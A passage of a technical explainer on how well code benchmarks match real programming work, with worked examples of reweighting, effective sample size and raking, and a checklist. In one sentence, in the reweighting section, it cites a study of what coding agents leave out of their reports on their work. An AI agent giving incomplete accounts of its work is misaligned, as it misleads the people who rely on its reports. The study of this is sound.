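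*Novelty* is the number of added lines divided by the total number of added and deleted lines. A change that only adds code scores 1, and one that replaces ten lines with ten others scores 0.5. The name is a little misleading, because adding a comment raises the score as much as adding a line of code.

*Centrality* is how important the affected code is to the rest of the project. It combines four measures:

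- the share of the project's internal imports that lead to the changed modules
- the share that come from them
- the share of commits in the previous 180 days that touched the same files
- the share of the project's code, weighted by complexity, that is in the changed functions

For each of the three properties, a statistical procedure grouped benchmarks with similar values. It sorted the five benchmarks into four groups each time, so only one pair shared a group, and that pair was different for each property. Seven of the ten possible pairs therefore differ in all three properties, and the other three differ in two. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differ in all three, although both consist mostly of bug fixes.

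Some of these differences may be modest, because the procedure could separate benchmarks only 0.2 standard deviations apart, which researchers usually call a small effect. It also treated tasks as independent, although many come from the same project.

The rules for building the benchmarks explain part of the result. FeatureBench's novelty scores are close to 1 because its tasks require models to restore deleted code. FEA-Bench has the lowest centrality of the three feature benchmarks, probably because new functions have little history and few other modules depend on them yet. FeatBench resembles SWE-Gym Lite in novelty, since both mostly involve changes to existing code.

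Shayanfar and colleagues also ran six AI agents on every task, three using Claude models of different sizes and three using Qwen models, for a total of 14,922 runs. For all six agents, the solved tasks tended to have less spread and lower centrality than the unsolved ones. The associations were weak to moderate, from 0.14 to 0.35 on a scale where 1 is the strongest. Novelty showed no consistent trend. Changes that mixed additions and deletions made up a larger share of the failures than of the successes.

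This suggests that a benchmark with many small, local changes would give higher scores than one with many changes to central code. But the analysis pooled all five benchmarks, and FEA-Bench supplied 56% of the tasks. Some of the association may come from other differences between the benchmarks, such as FEA-Bench's hints about the names and arguments of the functions to write.

The agents' answers also differed in size from the reference solutions, which is another reason not to count features in those solutions alone. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, solved 1,083 tasks. Its accepted changes tended to be larger than the reference solutions in FeatBench and smaller in FeatureBench, where comments and documentation make up a third of the reference lines. The Qwen agents changed more than twice as many files as the reference solution in about 60% to 70% of the tasks they solved.

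None of these measures counts language features directly, so two benchmarks could have the same spread, novelty and centrality but differ greatly in how much exception handling or database code they contain.

### Stored code and requested work

A repository contains code that programmers have written over many years, which may differ from what they now ask an AI model to do. They might write simple functions themselves and delegate tedious changes to a model, or do the reverse. Three benchmarks start from evidence about AI use instead of a general sample of code.

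*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Harvest, a benchmark built from requests that developers at Meta typed to an AI coding assistant. Each of its 132 tasks pairs the original request with the code change that the developer accepted. The most common language is Hack, which Meta developed from PHP and few public benchmarks include. Python, C++ and Kotlin follow. Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and new features are the most common kinds of task. Bug fixes are less common, and no kind makes up more than a quarter of the tasks.

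This is probably closer to Meta's real mix than SWE-bench is, but the 132 tasks are what remained from tens of thousands of code changes. The filters removed several kinds of work:

- conversations in which the developer sent more than one message
- requests that never led to an accepted change
- changes to documentation or only to the appearance of an interface
- vague requests
- changes without a test that failed before and passed afterwards

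The last rule tends to exclude tasks that delete unused code, because a correct deletion rarely makes a failing test pass. Jha and colleagues expect the remaining tasks to be cleaner and better specified than ordinary requests.

Even the order of the filters changed the mix. The team initially ran the tests once on each change, then checked whether they were relevant to it, which left 108 tasks. Checking relevance first left 132, including tasks in Kotlin, Swift and TypeScript that the first version lacked. But this order kept only 60% of the earlier tasks about removing unused code.

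Counting language features in Harvest would also require care, because its changes vary enormously in size. The median change is 39 lines, but the largest is 77,879. Given the published mean of 698 lines, that one change contains about 85% of all the changed lines. Pooled feature shares would mostly describe that change, so the median share across tasks would be safer.

*DevBench* draws on a much larger record of AI use, over a billion interactions with Microsoft's code-completion tools. The team sampled 50,000 completions, balanced across six languages, and included extra cases in which developers had rejected or heavily edited the model's suggestion. Three researchers labelled 3,000 of these and grouped them into six categories, such as using a library correctly or continuing a pattern. AI models then wrote new tasks for each category.

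The final benchmark has 50 tasks for each combination of language and category, so developers' behaviour determined which categories exist but not how much each one counts. The team calls it a balanced diagnostic test "rather than a proportional sample". Because the benchmark concentrates on situations that caused trouble, the best model's score of 43.5% doesn't mean developers would reject most of its suggestions.

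For *RealisticCodeBench*, Yu, Chen and colleagues searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and collected over 2,100 pieces of code that developers had accepted from an AI model and published. This favours tasks that models could already do. The team chose this deliberately because they believed that developers mostly use models for work that the models handle reliably. The method also misses AI-written code that developers don't label or that never reaches a public repository.

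The team then removed very simple code, code that was hard to test and tasks that resembled one another, which left 376. Removing near-duplicates makes a benchmark more varied but no longer shows how common each task is. If hundreds of developers ask for a function that checks email addresses, the task appears once, the same as a task that only one person requested.

Translation changed the mix again. Only 26 of the 376 original samples were in Java, but the benchmark has 307 Java tasks because the team converted most of the problems into other languages. The Java tasks therefore mostly reflect what people asked for in Python or JavaScript. Only 12 of the 376 problems ask for a class, so the benchmark barely tests object-oriented design, even though it comes from real use.

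Yu and colleagues found that some models did much worse on the new tasks than on HumanEval. CodeGeeX4-9B, for example, scored 82.3% on HumanEval and 54.0% on the new Python tasks. The new tasks are also longer, with Python reference solutions averaging 35 lines, so the drop may not be due to a more realistic mix of features.

### Real tasks with unrealistic requests

Benchmark tasks can also differ from real requests in how much information they give. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro with 718 requests that people had typed to coding agents. It found that 88% of the real requests gave little information beyond the problem itself, compared with 7% of the benchmark tasks. The benchmark tasks often included steps for reproducing a bug or a description of the correct behaviour.

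The researchers rewrote 381 of the benchmark tasks to resemble the real requests and tested seven models on both versions. Solve rates fell by 6.4 percentage points on average. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, although the two models it overtook had been only about a point ahead. The code, tests and reference solutions stayed the same, so the drop can't have come from a different mix of language features.

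In further tests on bug fixes, stating the desired behaviour raised the solve rate by about eight points, while giving steps to reproduce the bug had no measurable benefit. However, Kim and colleagues used only the first message of each real conversation, and developers can add missing details in later messages. The drop may therefore overstate how much brief requests reduce success in practice.

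## Choosing a target mix and correcting a score

Correcting a score for an unrepresentative mix of tasks requires first choosing a target mix. The mix should match real usage if the score is meant to predict everyday performance, cover every feature equally if it is meant to diagnose weaknesses, and give extra weight to tasks where failure is serious if it is meant to give assurance that a model won't fail on them. The correction is simple arithmetic, but it works only for kinds of tasks that the benchmark already contains.

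### Matching real usage

If a benchmark's mix of tasks matches what programmers do, its score estimates how often a model would succeed at everyday work. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues defend matching this mix on grounds of distributive fairness, which holds that shares should be appropriate rather than equal. On this view, a benchmark should contain few closures because programmers write few.

Choosing a target mix is difficult mainly because real usage varies. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts. About 30% of the prompts concerned software development, a share that suits programmers better than most other users. More than 1,000 prompts were just greetings, and 205 were versions of the question "How many r's are in strawberry?" These prompts are real usage, but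 few people choosing a model would want their results to depend on them.

A representative sample is useful only if it represents the right population. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed people who use AI and weighted the answers to match AI users, because matching all adults would have shifted the sample towards people who don't use AI. Similarly, the overall mix of code on GitHub is the wrong target for a team that wants a model only to write tests.

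Usage also changes over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found, across 19 open models and 12 benchmarks, that recent evaluations predicted a model's near-future performance better than older ones did. A target mix therefore needs a date and has to be updated.

### Equal coverage

In a 500-task benchmark that matches real usage, a feature needed in 1% of the work gets about five tasks, too few to measure how well a model handles it. Dividing the 500 tasks equally among 20 features gives each one 25. PythonSaga also divides its tasks equally, with five per concept. An equal split makes sense for finding out which features a model handles badly.

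However, the average score on such a benchmark doesn't reflect anyone's actual mix of work, and it can be too high. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) illustrates this with a bridge made of alternating 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the distance across the bridge is on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. If the long spans are the weak ones, the bridge is less safe to cross than the 5-metre average suggests. Similarly, equal weighting overstates a model's reliability if the model is weakest at the most common work.

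GPT-4o-mini's plain average score across the 11 knowledge units (KUs) with new tasks is 0.50. Weighting each score by the KU's share in real projects lowers the average to 0.34, because the model does badly on the two most common of these KUs, Object-Oriented Programming and Exception Handling.

### The cost of failure

A mistake in code that formats a report may waste a few minutes, but one in code that handles a failed payment can do far more harm. Gans therefore suggests weighting areas of work by what is at stake as well as how often they come up.

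Estimates of how serious each failure would be are usually guesses, however, and a few guesses can decide the result. If five tasks out of 100 get 20 times the normal weight, they determine 51% of the score. An average also lets success on low-stakes tasks make up for failure on dangerous ones. For assurance, it is better to set a minimum pass rate for each high-stakes group and report those groups separately, as Gans recommends for tests of rare but serious failures. This takes many tasks, because being 95% confident that a model fails less than 1% of the time at one kind of work requires about 300 independent tasks of that kind without a failure.

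Usage is therefore the best target for prediction, equal coverage for diagnosis, and cost for assurance. But the number of tasks for a feature and its weight are separate choices. A benchmark can have 50 tasks for every feature, so that each score is reasonably precise, and still weight those scores by usage in the total. This avoids most of the conflict between usage and equal coverage.

The choice of mix matters even when it changes scores by only a few points. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* drew sets of 1,000 questions in four mixes and tested 15 open models on them. In English, a model's accuracy varied between the mixes by 3.4 percentage points on average and by 5.0 at most. The top two models on a general set swapped places on a set built for a legal chatbot.

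### Reporting scores by feature

The easiest remedy is to publish the pass rate and the number of tasks for each group, so that readers can apply their own weights. Jung and colleagues built an interface that does this for LMArena, and ten people tried it in a study.

Separate scores show differences that a single average hides. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compared pairs of models whose overall English scores were within five points of each other. The median gap in overall score was 1.2 points, but the median pair differed by an average of 4.7 points on individual subjects. Some of that larger gap is probably noise, because each subject has fewer questions than the whole set.

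When scores are reported by feature, a task can count towards several features. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, recommend treating each label as a separate question, and grouping tasks by a combination of labels only if performance on that combination is of interest. This works for a table of scores but not for a single weighted total, because overlapping groups would count some tasks more than once.

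### Reweighting existing tasks

As before, group i makes up a fraction wᵢ of the benchmark and tᵢ of the target mix, and a model passes a fraction aᵢ of its tasks. Give every task in the group the weight

rᵢ = tᵢ / wᵢ

The weighted average over all tasks is then Σ tᵢaᵢ, the score on the target mix. A group half as common in the benchmark as in the target gets a weight of 2. Zhang and colleagues use the same ratio to define a score for deployed models, and Gans suggests estimating the target fractions from usage logs.

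Reweighting doesn't require running the models again. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) corrected a set of puzzles, which slightly changed the number of tasks in each family. It then recalculated the old overall scores from each family's accuracy and its new number of tasks. The paper calls the comparison approximate because the corrections also changed some of the puzzles themselves.

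The adjustment is often small. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), which measures what coding agents omit from their reports, sampled important items too often. Reweighting 20 groups to correct for this, with weights from 0.88 to 2.38, changed the paper's main gap by only 0.0085.

The formula fails for a group with no tasks, because wᵢ is then zero. HumanEval has no networking tasks, for example, so no weighting of its results can measure performance on networking code. One can only reweight the groups that have tasks to match the tested part of the target, and give bounds for the rest.

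### Effective sample size

Large weights make a score depend on a few tasks. The usual measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted tasks that would give about the same precision:

n(effective) = (Σ r)² / Σ r²

Both sums run over all the tasks. If every weight is the same, the result is simply the number of tasks.

Suppose two of HumanEval's 164 tasks involve exception handling and 20% of the target work needs it. Each of the two tasks then gets a weight of 0.2 / (2/164), or 16.4, and each of the other 162 gets 0.81. The effective sample size is 42, so the reweighted benchmark is about as informative as 42 equally weighted tasks. If a model passes 90% of the other tasks, its reweighted score is 0.92, 0.82 or 0.72, depending on whether it passes both of the exception-handling tasks, one or neither.

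Capping the weights at, say, 5 would reduce the two exception-handling tasks' share of the score from 20% to 7%. The score would be more stable but would no longer describe the target mix. Adding exception-handling tasks is a better solution, since 40 more would raise the effective sample size from 42 to 204, while 40 more tasks of other kinds would raise it only to 43.

### Differences within groups

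Reweighting can't correct for real tasks being harder than benchmark tasks in the same group. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without new labelled data commonly assume no such difference. The brief requests that Kim and colleagues tested are one example of this difference.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, derive a limit on the error that an omitted variable such as difficulty can cause. Applied to a reweighted pass rate, it is

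error ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

Here σ is the typical variation in results within the groups, and ν² is the average squared weight. C_Y² is the fraction of the variation within groups that the omitted variable would explain, and C_D² is the proportion by which including that variable would raise the average squared weight. ρ measures how strongly those two effects coincide and is at most 1.

In the HumanEval example, σ is about 0.3 and ν² is 3.9. If C_Y² and C_D² are both 0.1, the error could be as large as 6 percentage points, compared with 3 points if the weights were equal. Large weights therefore increase the possible bias as well as the random error. C_Y and C_D can't be calculated from the benchmark alone because they describe something unmeasured, but Lin and colleagues suggest choosing plausible values by comparison with measured variables.

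Grouping tasks by difficulty as well as by language feature can reduce the problem. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote prompts in different writing styles, which may have succeeded more often for easy questions than for hard ones. To correct for this, it grouped the questions by the average score of all the models tested and weighted each group to match the original dataset. Doing the same for code would require knowing how difficult real programming tasks are for models, which is harder to find out than which features the tasks use.

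### Raking for overlapping features

A researcher may know that 40% of the target tasks need classes and 30% need exception handling, but not how many need both. *Raking* adjusts the weights to match several such percentages at once. Survey researchers use it, for example, to match a sample to a population's age and education levels.

The method matches one total to its target, then the other, and repeats until both match. The table shows the method on an imaginary benchmark of 100 tasks, where 25 need classes and 10 need exception handling.

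| What the task needs | Pass rate | Tasks | After matching classes | After matching exception handling | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.90 | 70 | 56 | 44.5 | 48.3 |
| A class only | 0.80 | 20 | 32 | 25.5 | 21.7 |
| Exception handling only | 0.60 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 11.7 |
| Both | 0.40 | 5 | 8 | 20 | 18.3 |

To bring tasks with classes to 40% of the total weight, the procedure multiplies their weights by 1.6 and all other weights by 0.8. It then multiplies the weights of tasks with exception handling by 2.5 and the rest by about 0.8. This second step raises the class share to 45.5%, so the procedure adjusts the class weights again, and after a few rounds both shares match their targets. The model's score falls from 0.84 to 0.75, and the effective sample size falls from 100 to 66.

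Raking keeps the benchmark's association between the features, which may differ from the association in real repositories. In this example, the association has little effect on the score, which would be 0.77 if no real task needed both features and 0.74 if every task with exception handling also needed a class. The difference would be larger if the model handled each feature well separately but failed when it had to combine them.

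With 20 features, raking needs 20 totals instead of over a million combinations. It can't correct for a feature that is missing from the benchmark, and the weights can become extreme if many features are rare.

### Adding new tasks

If there is money for new tasks, it is best to decide in advance how many to collect from each group. This is called *stratified sampling*, and *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) explains why it makes an average more precise. The variance of a random sample comes partly from differences within groups and partly from differences between them, and fixing the number from each group removes the second part.

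Fixing the number of tasks in each group may reduce the standard error of a single overall score only modestly. Suppose 75% of the target tasks are basic and 25% are class-based, and a model passes 90% of the basic tasks and 50% of the class-based ones. The standard error is 2.8 points with 200 tasks drawn at random, and 2.5 points with exactly 150 basic and 50 class-based tasks. More importantly, fixing the counts keeps any group from ending up with only two tasks by chance.

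A team can draw new tasks from its own repositories. Shayanfar and colleagues advise teams to compare a benchmark's changes with changes they have already completed. Those completed changes can also supply the target mix. If a team labels 200 recent changes and finds that 17% need a certain feature, the 95% confidence interval for the true proportion is about 17% plus or minus five percentage points. Past changes may still differ from the work the team intends to give a model.

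Synthetic tasks are useful where real tasks with working tests are scarce, as with networking or databases. Their descriptions, solutions and tests need checking, and they should be about as hard as the work they represent. Otherwise, they fill the gap in features but introduce a new error. The 440 tasks by Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues had problems with both quality and difficulty. The weight of synthetic tasks in the total also shouldn't depend on how many there are.

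### Reweighting GPT-4o-mini's score

Those 440 tasks make up 73% of the enlarged HumanEval, although the KUs they target account for only 17% of feature uses in real projects. A task about classes also contains many operators and variables, so it takes many such tasks to bring the benchmark's feature shares into line with those of real projects. The tasks are spread equally, about 40 per KU, so closures count as much as classes.

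A different calculation weights each KU by its share in the projects, with the shares in the table rescaled to add up to 100%. It uses GPT-4o-mini's HumanEval score of 0.89 for the nine KUs that the new tasks don't target, and the model's published scores on the new tasks for the other 11.

| Knowledge units | Share in projects | GPT-4o-mini's pass@1 | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine without new tasks | 82.9% | 0.89 | 0.738 |
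| Object-Oriented Programming | 8.4% | 0.33 | 0.028 |
| Exception Handling | 4.1% | 0.20 | 0.008 |
| Networking | 1.3% | 0.47 | 0.006 |
| The other eight | 3.3% | 0.47 on average | 0.016 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.80 |

The result is 0.80, compared with 0.63 in the enlarged benchmark. GPT-4o-mini's score falls by 9 to 10 points instead of 26, with the same test results. If each KU has 40 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about four points.

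The 0.80 combines results on HumanEval's mostly easy tasks with results on harder tasks, some of which are faulty, so it isn't an estimate of how often the model succeeds in real projects. The weights are also questionable, because a feature's share of uses doesn't measure how many tasks need it.

Weights based on presence in files would give a very different result. The published Gini index for Exception Handling in real projects is 0.32, and a label on the accompanying chart suggests it was calculated across files. The index can't be lower than the proportion of files without the feature, so if the label is right, at least 68% of the files use exception handling and therefore at least one of the 11 KUs.

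The next table shows how the scores of GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemma3 depend on the proportion of work that needs any of the 11 KUs. It keeps their relative weights fixed and uses each model's HumanEval score for the remaining work.

| Work that needs any of the 11 KUs | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma3 |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (their share of uses) | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 34% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 68% (minimum share of files) | 0.51 | 0.60 |

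GPT-4o-mini leads if the proportion is below about 34%, and Gemma3 leads above that. The right proportion is probably between 17% and 68%, since a typical task involves less code than a whole file but more than a single use of a feature. Labelling a few hundred real tasks would narrow this range far more than counting operators more exactly.

When the weights are this uncertain, publishing several results is better than choosing one. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) combined four tests of mathematics, science and truthfulness with weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, then tried other weights. One version of Google's Gemma 4 came first under the original weights and three alternatives. A smaller version, with a different prompting method, came first when the tests counted equally or when truthfulness counted most.

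### A checklist

Cao and colleagues developed a 55-item checklist for code benchmarks in general. Of the 30 benchmarks they examined most closely, 20% didn't specify which abilities they tested, and 23% didn't specify the intended application. A shorter list covers the main risks in publishing or judging a comparison of language features.

1. State what the score is for, which target mix it uses, where that mix comes from and its date.
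2. Name the benchmark version, the list of features, the counting tool and the unit, and apply the same rules to tasks and repositories.
3. Publish the counts for each task and file, so that others can group them differently.
4. Give a range for the distance between the two mixes by resampling whole projects and tasks, and show which features contribute most to it.
5. Give the pass rate and number of tasks for every group, including groups with no tasks.
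6. Show the original score next to any reweighted one, with the largest weight and the effective sample size.
7. Try at least one other reasonable set of weights and report whether the ranking of models changes.
8. Give bounds for work that the benchmark doesn't test.
9. Before blaming a low score on a feature, compare tasks that are equally difficult without it.
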